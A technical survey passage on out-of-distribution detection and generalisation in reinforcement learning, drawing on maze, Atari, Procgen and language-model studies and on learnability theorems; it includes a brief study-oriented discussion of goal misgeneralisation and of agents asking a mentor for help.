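| Smudged camera | Outside the scheme, since the state is the same | Unreachable and OOD | Sensory anomaly | Environment-based OOD | Unknown because the environment changed, similar by task |

Prashant and colleagues would count an alarm in the corner as a correct detection because the robot has little experience there, but Nasvytis and colleagues would count it as a false alarm because nothing in the environment has changed.

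The disagreement about maze 1,001 comes from two different distributions over levels. One contains only the 1,000 training mazes $c_1, \dots, c_{1000}$ and gives each a probability of 1/1,000:

$$\hat p(c) = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\mathbf{1}[c = c_i]$$

Under $\hat p$, maze 1,001 has probability zero. The other distribution is the generator's own, under which maze 1,001 is no stranger than maze 12. (Any particular large maze is extremely unlikely to come out of the generator, so "negligible probability" has to mean negligible compared with what the generator typically produces.)

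How Nasvytis and colleagues would classify the new maze depends on what counts as part of the state. If the state includes the walls, the transition function hasn't changed, because the rule that a robot can't drive through a wall is the same in every maze. If the state is only the robot's position, moving right from a given square may succeed in maze 12 and fail in maze 1,001. The transition function has then changed, so the new maze is a semantic anomaly.

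Conversely, if the state includes the floor's friction, a change in friction puts the robot in a new state but leaves the laws of motion unchanged. Whether the dynamics or the state is new therefore depends partly on how we define the state. For a detector, the practical difference is that the camera shows the walls, whereas friction can be detected only from how the robot moves.

A recent attempt to tidy up the terms comes from Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They split one step of interaction into five parts, with $o$ for the observation, $a$ for the action and $r$ for the reward:

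$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, o)\,p(s' \mid s, a)\,p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

At the start of an episode, $p(s)$ is the distribution of starting states. A distributional shift requires a change in the mechanism behind at least one of the five factors. Changes in the data that come only from learning don't count, so the robot's avoidance of the corner is not a shift. Doubled friction changes $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the smudge changes $p(o \mid s)$. A change in how the hardware runs the policy, such as lower numerical precision, can alter $p(a \mid s, o)$. Maze 1,001 remains ambiguous because a fixed layout is part of the starting state, and someone still has to decide whether $p(s)$ covers every maze the generator can produce or only the 1,000 mazes.

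Wibowo and colleagues also show that a shift can be undetectable from an agent's first observations. Suppose that in training an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera mirrors the image. Its first observation is still "left" 70% of the time, as in training. It can detect the change only by moving, when the image shifts the wrong way.

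The level generator, together with the physics and camera used in training, is the most useful source to compare against when separating the three kinds of state. By this standard, the corner and maze 1,001 are in distribution, while the doubled friction and the smudge are out of distribution. This source doesn't shift as the policy learns, but using it has two drawbacks. The agent may have almost no data about a state that counts as in distribution, and engineers have to know what the source can produce, which they do for a maze generator but not for a public road.

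### Nearly every new point is an extrapolation

Witty and colleagues use "interpolation" for off-policy states, but in most of machine learning the word has a geometric meaning. The *convex hull* of a set of points contains every weighted average of them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i = 1$$

The hull of three points in a plane is the triangle between them. A prediction is an interpolation if it falls inside the hull of the training data, and an extrapolation otherwise. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022) applies this distinction to state-action pairs, for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, and reports that errors in the value estimates tend to be low inside the hull or near its edge. This finding does not establish that "in distribution" means "inside the hull".

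Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this fails for data with many dimensions. They cite a theorem about $N$ points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point from the same ball falls inside the hull behaves as follows:

$$P(\text{inside the hull}) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d \end{cases}$$

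For 100 dimensions, the boundary is at about 11 trillion points. One maze image has 12,288 dimensions, because it has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each. Real images don't fill their space evenly, but Balestriero and colleagues show that even data with a simple underlying structure can have the same problem, such as points along a single curve that bends through many dimensions.

They also tested real data by running ImageNet photographs through a trained network that describes each one with 512 numbers, then keeping a random subset of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with 30, only 1% did. They conclude that being outside the hull doesn't indicate that a model will fail, since networks do very well on such test images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) likewise notes that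 data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even when the training and test data come from the same source.

The result is even stronger for mazes, because no maze is a weighted average of other mazes. A list of 625 digits can represent a maze of 25 by 25 cells, with 1 for a wall and 0 for an open cell. A weighted average of such lists can equal 0 or 1 in a given position only if every maze with a positive weight has that same digit there. An average that matches a maze in every position can therefore include only that maze. An agent could train on every maze of this size except one, and that one would still lie outside the hull.

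The hull also contains out-of-distribution images. For example, the average of two different maze images lies inside the hull, but it has half-transparent walls, which the generator would never produce. Being inside the hull is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a maze to be in distribution.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) disputes the claim that networks always extrapolate. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a network to compress the activity of the last hidden layer of image classifiers, which had 128 neurons. Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

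Both results can be true, because whether a point lies inside the hull depends on the coordinates. If a straight line is bent into an arc, the points between its ends no longer lie on the segment that joins them. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can mislead. When they compressed the corners of a high-dimensional cube into two dimensions, the plot seemed to show interpolation, although no corner lies in the hull of the others. The two sides largely agree on the use of the hull as a predictor. Bonnasse-Gahot found that a test image's closeness to training images was a better predictor of whether the network would classify it correctly than its membership in the hull.

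## How well do policies act in states they never saw?

Closeness to the training data also predicted success in an early test by Witty and colleagues (2018), whose agent played Amidar, an Atari game much like Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and scores the first time it covers each line segment. Five enemies move along the same lines, and the game ends when one touches the player.

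### One filled line

The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Every game started from the same position, and the agent's reward stopped improving after about 50 million training actions. The researchers then built a copy of Amidar that they could edit.

Three methods produced off-policy states, which the agent could reach but normally doesn't. In the first, the agent played for 100 to 900 steps and then made 10 or 20 random moves. In the other two, it took over a game partway through, either from a differently trained agent or from one of four human players.

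The unreachable states came from editing the board before play began. The edits removed up to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, filled in one to four segments, or started the player somewhere else. These states are strictly out of distribution because no ordinary game begins this way, but the changes are small.

In the researchers' main example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's score to about a tenth, even though the agent had less of the board left to cover. On boards with filled segments or a new starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and it often lost without covering any segment. Agents could learn to play these boards when trained on them. Those trained on boards with filled segments scored 77% of the original agent's normal score, and those trained with random starting positions scored 90%.

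In ordinary games, the agent's value estimates had small errors and were too high about as often as too low. In off-policy and unreachable states, the agent consistently overestimated how well it would do. The overestimates were largest where it played worst, so the estimates did not indicate that it would play badly.

The network's last layer was more informative. Witty and colleagues measured how far its activity in each test state was from its activity in training states, and the agent did worse as this distance grew. A detector could use that distance, but the researchers point out that a network could also fail by treating importantly different states as the same, in which case the distance would be small.

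Starting every training episode with 50 random actions was the most effective remedy. It nearly doubled the agent's total reward, both when the agent took over from humans and on every kind of edited board. Longer training raised the score in ordinary games but slightly reduced generalisation.

### How many levels are enough?

Amidar has one board, so it can't show what happens as an agent trains on more levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) tested this with CoinRun, a game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. It also used random mazes with sides of 3 to 25 cells. Unlike the mouse in the earlier example, the maze agent had a memory and saw only the 9 by 9 block of cells around it.

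The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so every failure on them occurred in distribution. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved.

| Training levels | CoinRun: training levels | CoinRun: new levels | Mazes: training levels | Mazes: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | not tested | not tested |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
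| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | not tested | not tested | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels solves nearly all of them but fails on a third of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap nearly closes in CoinRun but is still 12 percentage points in the mazes. A smaller network did worse, solving only 87.6% of new CoinRun levels after training on 16,000. Cobbe and colleagues found that, with 500 training levels, several standard remedies for overfitting helped, such as masking random patches of the image. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of them, which fits the Amidar result.

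In the later Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on all sixteen games, with 100 to 100,000 training levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and unseen levels. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough. The researchers suggest that easier levels teach skills that help with harder ones.

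In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order, and failing any level ended the episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

These scores are from 2018 and 2019, but the experimental design is still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on the first 200 levels of each Procgen game and tests on levels drawn from an unlimited set of later ones. Robots still have the problem too. The maze-trained policy that Jestel and colleagues tested in 2026 failed in about a quarter of new mazes from the same generator as its training mazes. Such scores also don't distinguish an agent that gets lost from one that moves skilfully towards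 the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

### Exploring more of the same levels

Engineers who can't make more levels can let the agent explore more of the ones they have. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* tested this in Four Rooms with 40 training starts, fading out the agent's random exploration over periods that ranged from 50,000 to 500,000 steps. Longer exploration hardly changed the training score but improved results on new starts, including those in unreachable levels.

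Exploration helps in reachable levels, which makes sense because the agent may have visited those states. Weltevrede and colleagues explain why it also helps in unreachable levels using an example with four training levels, each with a different background colour. In each level, the agent starts at the end of a different arm of a cross and has to reach the centre. On the shortest routes, the agent can choose the correct direction from the colour alone. A PPO agent learned all four levels but did not reliably reach the centre when the background had a new colour. If the agent also visits the other arms in every level, it sees each colour with each correct action, so colour no longer predicts which action is correct.

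Explore-Go, a method from Weltevrede and colleagues, begins each training episode with a phase of random length in which the agent explores and ignores rewards. The main agent starts where this phase ends and learns only from what follows. Weltevrede and colleagues later trained agents on 200 Four Rooms levels and tested them on 200 unreachable ones. Explore-Go improved the test scores of DQN and PPO. It also helped in a first-person game where the agent searches a labyrinth.

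Exploring more of an environment doesn't always improve generalisation. A method that explored throughout training covered more of Four Rooms than Explore-Go did, but it generalised less well and its value estimates were less accurate. When exploring, the agent often takes actions that its policy would not choose, so it rarely sees where its own choices would have led and has to learn from poor estimates. With Explore-Go, the agent follows its own policy from the unfamiliar state, so it sees where those choices lead.

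The evidence from Procgen is weaker. In the first experiments, Explore-Go did not clearly differ from PPO on new levels in 11 of the 16 games. It looked better in three and slightly worse in two. The researchers suspect that their exploration agent explored poorly. In the three games with apparent gains, other objects move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the player barely moves.

### A fork in a new maze

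Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that when there are few training levels, the policy that performs best on them can be the wrong kind of policy for new levels, even if both sets of levels come from the same source. They consider this a more fundamental problem than overfitting.

Two mazes can illustrate their argument. Suppose the mouse has trained on only a few mazes and comes to a fork in a new one. The image shows every wall, so a perfect maze reader could trace the route, but the mouse's network reads mazes imperfectly, and two possibilities fit what it has learned. In maze A, the cheese is down the left corridor and the right one is a dead end, while maze B is the reverse. Suppose the probability of maze A is 0.8.

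In a maze it knows, the mouse does best by always making the same correct turn. If it does that here, it always goes left. If the maze is B, it reaches the dead end, returns to the fork, sees the same image and goes left again until time runs out. With a 0.2 chance of maze B and time for 20 tries, it makes $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ wrong turns on average.

A mouse that goes left with probability $q$ at each visit will eventually find the cheese in either maze. Its average number of wrong turns, ignoring the time limit, is

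$$0.8\,\frac{1-q}{q} + 0.2\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This is smallest at $q = 2/3$. A mouse with memory can do better by trying the other corridor after a dead end.

| What the mouse does at the fork | Average wrong turns |
|---|---|
| Always goes left | 4 |
| Chooses at random with equal odds | 1 |
| Goes left two times in three | 0.8 |
| Goes left first, then right if that fails | 0.2 |

Ordinary training gives the mouse little reason to learn any of the better policies. In a maze it already knows, random turns only slow it down, and it never needs to recover from a dead end.

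Ghosh and colleagues call the mouse's real task an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent can't observe the whole state. Here the hidden part is which of the possible environments the agent is in, and it is hidden only because the agent lacks data. If $D$ is the training data, $M$ an environment that fits the data, and $J_M(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that environment, then the policy's expected return at test time is

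$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

The policy that maximises this average generally needs memory, or randomness if it has no memory. The difficulty disappears if one policy is best in every environment that fits the data, but not if it is best in only most of them.

One of their proofs is also relevant to fallbacks. To adapt it to the fork, suppose the two mazes are equally likely, the cheese gives a reward of 1, and the wrong corridor now contains a trap that gives −2 and ends the episode. Either corridor gives −0.5 on average, so the mouse should stay put and get 0. But in each individual maze, taking the correct corridor is better than staying put. An agent that learns only the best action in known mazes would therefore never learn to stop here, which is a reason for engineers to add a fallback.

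Ghosh and colleagues first tested the argument on pictures of clothing. The agent had up to 20 guesses to name the item and lost a point for each wrong one. A DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures either named a new item correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer. Two variants did better on new pictures, one by guessing at random after its first mistake and the other by working down a list of likely answers. All three did equally well on the training pictures, so no one could have picked the best from their training scores.

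They then trained groups of four policies on overlapping samples of Procgen levels, penalizing any policy that strayed from the group's combined choice. With 200 training levels, this method beat PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training, eventually below that of its random starting policy. The new method avoided this decline.

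### Changed rules for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The state is the text so far, with any images, and the action is the model's reply. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They started both methods from the same version of a Llama model and gave them equal computing power.

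In one task, the model has to combine four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. In further tests, models trained on black cards had to play with red ones, and models trained on routes in New York had to navigate cities around the world. All these changes put the test states out of distribution, whereas new hands under the old rules would be unseen in-distribution states.

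| Change between training and test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, streets as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, streets as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The figures for direction words are the share of single steps the model got right, and the others are success rates for whole tasks. Reinforcement learning improved every score and SFT lowered every score. But the model still failed 85% of the card problems under the new values, so "generalizes" here means only that the model improved. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed when the model could not yet follow the answer format, and that it could not restore generalisation after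 too much SFT.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) later confirmed that SFT can collapse in this way but disputed the reason. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, they trained models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. When the instructions changed, for instance to require "1" instead of "up", success usually fell to near zero. When the researchers gave models the new instructions but scored the answers by the old ones, success in Sokoban was about as high as in training. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they kept answering in the old vocabulary because the instructions had never varied in training. Giving the four moves random names in each training example largely fixed this.

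Lin and colleagues also report that SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning on harder puzzles if the examples include written reasoning, but that reasoning came from a model they had first trained on the task by reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise points to differences in experimental conditions, and notes that Chu and colleagues did not use examples with long written reasoning.

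The newest comparison gives each method a similar amount of data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did less well, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When both methods used about 138,000 attempts, including wrong ones, SFT did about as well. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of its examples came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model.

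So skills do carry over after reinforcement learning, but they can also carry over after SFT with suitable data. The gains in Hou and colleagues' experiment also varied widely. The score rose from 34.7 to 34.8 on one test and from 9.2 to 45.7 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. The starting score on MMLU-Pro is close to what guessing among ten options would give, so part of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format. It is also often unclear whether a language model's training text already included the test questions.

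### When novelty predicts failure

The maze results show how much could be gained by detecting that a level is new. Suppose half of the mazes a deployed agent encounters are training mazes and half are new ones from the same generator. A perfect OOD detector would raise no alarms, since every maze is in distribution, while a perfect novelty detector would raise one in every new maze and only there.

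With 1,000 training mazes, Cobbe and colleagues' agent failed in 31.9% of new mazes and 7.9% of old ones. If half the mazes were new, a detector that flagged every new maze and no old ones would catch 80% of failures, but it would also flag 43% of successful episodes, giving an AUROC of 0.69 for predicting failure. With 128,000 training mazes, the agent failed in about 0.9% of both new and old mazes. The detector would still distinguish new mazes from old ones perfectly, but its AUROC for failure would be 0.49, no better than chance.

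## Can any detector separate them in principle?

The perfect detector of new mazes in that comparison is quite realistic. If someone kept the training data, a detector can look up whether a state occurred in it. At 12,288 bytes per image, all the images from Cobbe and colleagues' 200 million steps in one maze would fill about 2.5 terabytes. A detector could instead store a 16-byte fingerprint of each image, which takes 3.2 gigabytes, and check whether the current image's fingerprint is on the list. Two different images will almost never have the same fingerprint.

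The lookup compares observations, so it would miss a change in friction that doesn't show in the image. It is also useless to a company that buys a policy without its training data. With real sensors, exact matches are rare, so the detector would report almost every state as unseen, which is correct but unhelpful. Accepting near matches solves this only if engineers can say which differences matter.

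### What else could the source produce?

Engineers who don't have the generator's code must infer from samples what else the generator could produce in order to tell unseen in-distribution states from OOD ones. Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022).

In their setting, an algorithm receives $n$ independent samples $S$ from the in-distribution source and no OOD samples at all. It then picks a detector $h$ from a set of candidates $H$. In the test, an unknown share $\alpha$ of the states comes from an OOD source. (The full version also requires the algorithm to sort in-distribution inputs into classes.) The detector's risk is its expected error,

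$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the false-alarm rate and $R_{\text{out}}$ the share of OOD states that the detector misses. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_\alpha(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_\alpha(h)\Big] \leq \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every $\alpha$ and every pair of sources that the engineers consider possible. A single algorithm has to work for all the pairs, because nobody knows in advance which OOD states will turn up.

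If the engineers rule nothing out, detection is not learnable for any $H$ that offers a real choice of detectors, because both sources can produce the same state. Suppose a certain kind of junction makes up 20% of in-distribution states and 60% of OOD states. Flagging it reduces the risk only if $0.6\alpha > 0.2(1-\alpha)$, or $\alpha > 0.25$. The training data contain no information about $\alpha$ or the 60%, so the algorithm has no basis for deciding whether to flag the junction.

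Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem, which shows that learning to separate the sources can be impossible even when they never produce the same state. The theorem applies when $H$ has a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many points its detectors can label in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning works. The theorem also requires that for each state, at least one detector in $H$ flags it, and that there is no cap on how many states a detector may accept.

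They also found that detection is learnable when the sources don't overlap, the number of possible states is finite, and $H$ contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that flags everything. When the sources don't overlap and the detectors are built from large enough fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible states is finite.

Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible 64 by 64 colour images has 29,593 digits. The guarantee applies only as the amount of training data grows without limit. Even a detector that flags everything absent from its training data satisfies it, because that data will eventually include nearly everything the source produces. Suppose a small generator can make a million mazes, all equally likely. After 1,000 training mazes, this detector would still wrongly flag 99.9% of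 the mazes the generator produces. Reducing that to 1% would take about 4.6 million training mazes.

Another theorem assumes that engineers have narrowed the in-distribution source down to a finite list and that all states lie in a bounded region. Detection is then learnable exactly when $H$ contains a suitable detector for each listed source and each margin of error. That detector's false-alarm rate and miss rate must each be within the margin of the lowest that $H$ allows, whichever OOD source is paired with the listed one. The engineers therefore need to know something about the OOD states too.

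The difficulty remains even without a fixed threshold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to the AUROC and concluded that different situations need different algorithms.

### How much do engineers have to assume?

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the algorithm draw as many training samples as it needs, without a limit set in advance. Even then, the absence of overlap is not enough to make OOD detection learnable.

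The proof uses detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. A learner can't tell from samples which number is the exception, because any finite sample leaves out almost all the numbers. For every learning rule, some pair of non-overlapping sources makes the expected error at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. If 10% of states are OOD ($\alpha = 0.1$), this lower bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

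The table shows what happens when engineers add further assumptions to the absence of overlap.

| Added assumption | Learnable with no limit on samples? | Learnable with a limit set in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates the two sources | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution region has a known maximum size |
| The probability density of one source is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution region has a known maximum size |
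| The in-distribution region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The in-distribution region is convex and its source has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Most of the positive results rely on an algorithm that checks every pair of sources consistent with the training data and the assumptions, and accepts a state only if it is not OOD under any of them. If the assumptions are true, this detector never misses an OOD state. Stronger assumptions leave fewer pairs to check, which reduces false alarms.

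If the minimum distance is known, the algorithm can accept every state within that distance of a training state. This might suit a factory robot that needs to recognise daylight, but it works badly for mazes. If the generator makes only solvable mazes, adding one wall can produce a maze it would never make, because the mouse can no longer reach the cheese. That maze differs from an ordinary one in a single cell, although two ordinary mazes may differ in a hundred. The minimum distance is then so small that the detector can accept only the training mazes. Convexity doesn't hold either, since the average of two mazes isn't a maze.

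These theorems also assume independent samples from a fixed source. This assumption holds for mazes drawn from a generator, but not for the successive states of an agent whose policy is changing.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Knowing exactly where a state came from isn't enough to determine whether the policy will succeed there. Success depends on which action is right in the new state, and the training data may be compatible with more than one right action.

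Let $D$ be everything recorded in training, including the rewards, and let $x$ be a new observation. A detector computes a score $g(D, x, U)$, where $U$ stands for any random numbers used in training or scoring. The score can use the policy's weights, value estimates and internal activity, because all of these are computed from $D$, $x$ and $U$.

Now imagine two worlds, $W_1$ and $W_2$, that agree on every training state. At $x$, going left is correct in $W_1$ and going right is correct in $W_2$. Training gives the agent the same data in both worlds, and therefore the same policy. Suppose this policy goes left at $x$. It succeeds in $W_1$ and fails in $W_2$, yet for every threshold $c$

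$$P\big(g(D, x, U) > c \mid W_1\big) = P\big(g(D, x, U) > c \mid W_2\big)$$

The left side is the false-alarm rate and the right side is the detection rate. They are equal at every threshold, so the AUROC for telling success from failure at $x$ is 0.5. A better scoring function or a larger network can't change this, because the detector has the same inputs in both worlds.

In a thought experiment about AI alignment, an agent learns to go through mazes to a red door, which is the only door and the only red object in training. It then faces a maze with a blue door and a red window. Its training rewards fit the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" equally well. If the policy heads for the blue door, it succeeds in the world where the goal is to reach a door and fails in the world where the goal is to reach something red.

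An OOD detector could correctly flag the blue door here, since none appeared in training. But no score computed from the training data and the current image can determine whether the agent is going to the right object. If the episode continues after a wrong choice, the agent can visit both objects and lose only a little time. Visiting both may still not be enough, since every training episode ended at the red door and the agent can't tell from the data whether the reward was for reaching the door or for staying beside it.

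If a wrong choice ends the episode, asking which goal is intended can increase the agent's expected reward. Suppose the correct object gives a reward of 1, and the designers consider "reach a door" 60% likely to be the intended goal and "reach something red" 40% likely. Going to the door gives 0.6 on average, while a reliable answer would guarantee 1, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 0.4. The 60% comes from the designers' judgement, since the training data fit both goals equally well.

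The construction doesn't apply to every new state. In maze 1,001, the image shows the walls and the cheese, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the correct turn. A search program could check the policy's choice before the mouse moves. The mouse's network may still choose the wrong turn because of its own limits, but a detector that uses the rules could predict that failure.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, use two worlds to prove a related result for an agent that can learn from its attempts. At each step, the agent either follows an existing policy or does nothing and receives 0. The distance $\lVert x \rVert$ measures how far an input is from the familiar input 0. Following the policy gives one of two rewards, depending on the world:

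$$r^{+}(x) = 1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad r^{-}(x) = 1 - L\lVert x \rVert$$

The rewards in the two worlds agree at the familiar input and move apart at a rate $L$ with distance from it. Suppose $L = 1$, the two worlds are equally likely, and the agent meets 100 inputs, all at distance 100. If the agent always does nothing, it loses 50 on average, because in the good world it gives up a reward of 1 each time. If it follows the policy even once, it loses at least 49.5 on average, because in the bad world it loses 99. An attempt might reveal which world the agent is in, but only after the loss. Liaw and Plaut show that when all $T$ inputs lie at distance $T$, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per step shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

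### Asking for help

An agent can do better if it has another source of information and some reason to think that similar situations call for similar actions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that has both. At each of $T$ steps, the agent observes an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes $\mu_t(x, y)$, the probability that action $y$ avoids catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, on input $x$.

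Their main assumption is *local generalization*. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, then for any other input $x'$

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \leq L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

An action the mentor chose in one situation is therefore nearly as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. If $L = 0.1$ and the inputs are 0.02 apart, reusing the action adds at most 0.002 to the risk. Two worlds that agree on the first input can then differ only slightly on the second. This limit gives little protection at the blue door if the nearest familiar situation is far away.

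The assumption isn't sufficient on its own. In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so asking about one section teaches the agent nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections on a line from 0 to 1, $L = 1$, and the agent has asked about very few of them. Each wrong action then has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But if the agent guesses for a million steps and is wrong half the time, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

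Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in an approximate version of this class and uses the weights to propose an action. It then finds the nearest input for which the mentor recommended the same action. If that input is too far away, the agent asks the mentor, and otherwise it acts. It also occasionally asks at random to correct the weights.

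The *regret* is the mentor's probability of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe minus the agent's. With two possible actions and $n$-dimensional inputs, the expected regret is at most a constant times

$$\frac{L\,d\,\ln T}{\sigma\,T^{1/(2n+1)}}$$

The price is the questions. The expected share of steps in which the agent asks is at most a constant times

$$\frac{w^n + (d/\sigma)\ln T}{T^{1/(4n+2)}}$$

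Here $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $\sigma$ how evenly the inputs are spread, and $w$ the greatest distance between any two inputs. As $T$ grows, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of steps in which it asks for help goes to zero.

That share falls very slowly when the inputs have many dimensions. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the other factors, the bound scales like this:

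| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, for a million steps | Steps needed to reduce the share to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 million |
| 2 | 25% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 72% | $10^{42}$ |

A maze image has 12,288 dimensions, so the bound would allow an agent to ask a question at almost every step. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and an actual agent might need far fewer questions.

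*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions affect later states, possibly permanently. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. Both the shortfall and the number of questions grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ the number of dimensions. For ten dimensions and a million steps, this corresponds to asking a question on 53% of steps.

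They admit that both figures are barely better than growth proportional to $T$ when $n$ is large. Their agent also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect OOD detector. For example, X-ray spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the distance measure has to place them far apart. The theorems therefore show what an agent could do with a good detector, but they don't show how to build one. The agent also never has to tell success from failure in an unfamiliar state, because it asks the mentor instead.

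An agent without a mentor can choose not to act in unfamiliar situations. Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that follows the existing policy only within a distance of $\ln T$ from the familiar input, and stops following it in any small region where it has produced bad results. When inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average loss per step goes to zero. This guarantee requires that rewards change gradually with distance and that doing nothing is always safe. The second condition fails for a car in traffic, where stopping can be dangerous.

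### One toss or many

Detection is easier when the detector can judge a sequence of states instead of a single one. Suppose a training coin lands heads 30% of the time, and a second coin lands heads 70% of the time. Heads on a single toss is more likely with the second coin, but not unusual for either. A detector that raises an alarm on heads has a false-alarm rate of 30% and misses the second coin 30% of the time.

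Now suppose all the tosses come from the same coin, and the detector raises an alarm if more than half are heads. Both error rates shrink but remain equal.

| Tosses | False-alarm rate and miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 11 | 7.8% |
| 21 | 2.6% |
| 51 | 0.14% |

In general, if the coins' probabilities of heads differ by $\Delta$ and the threshold lies halfway between them, each error rate after $n$ tosses is at most

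$$e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

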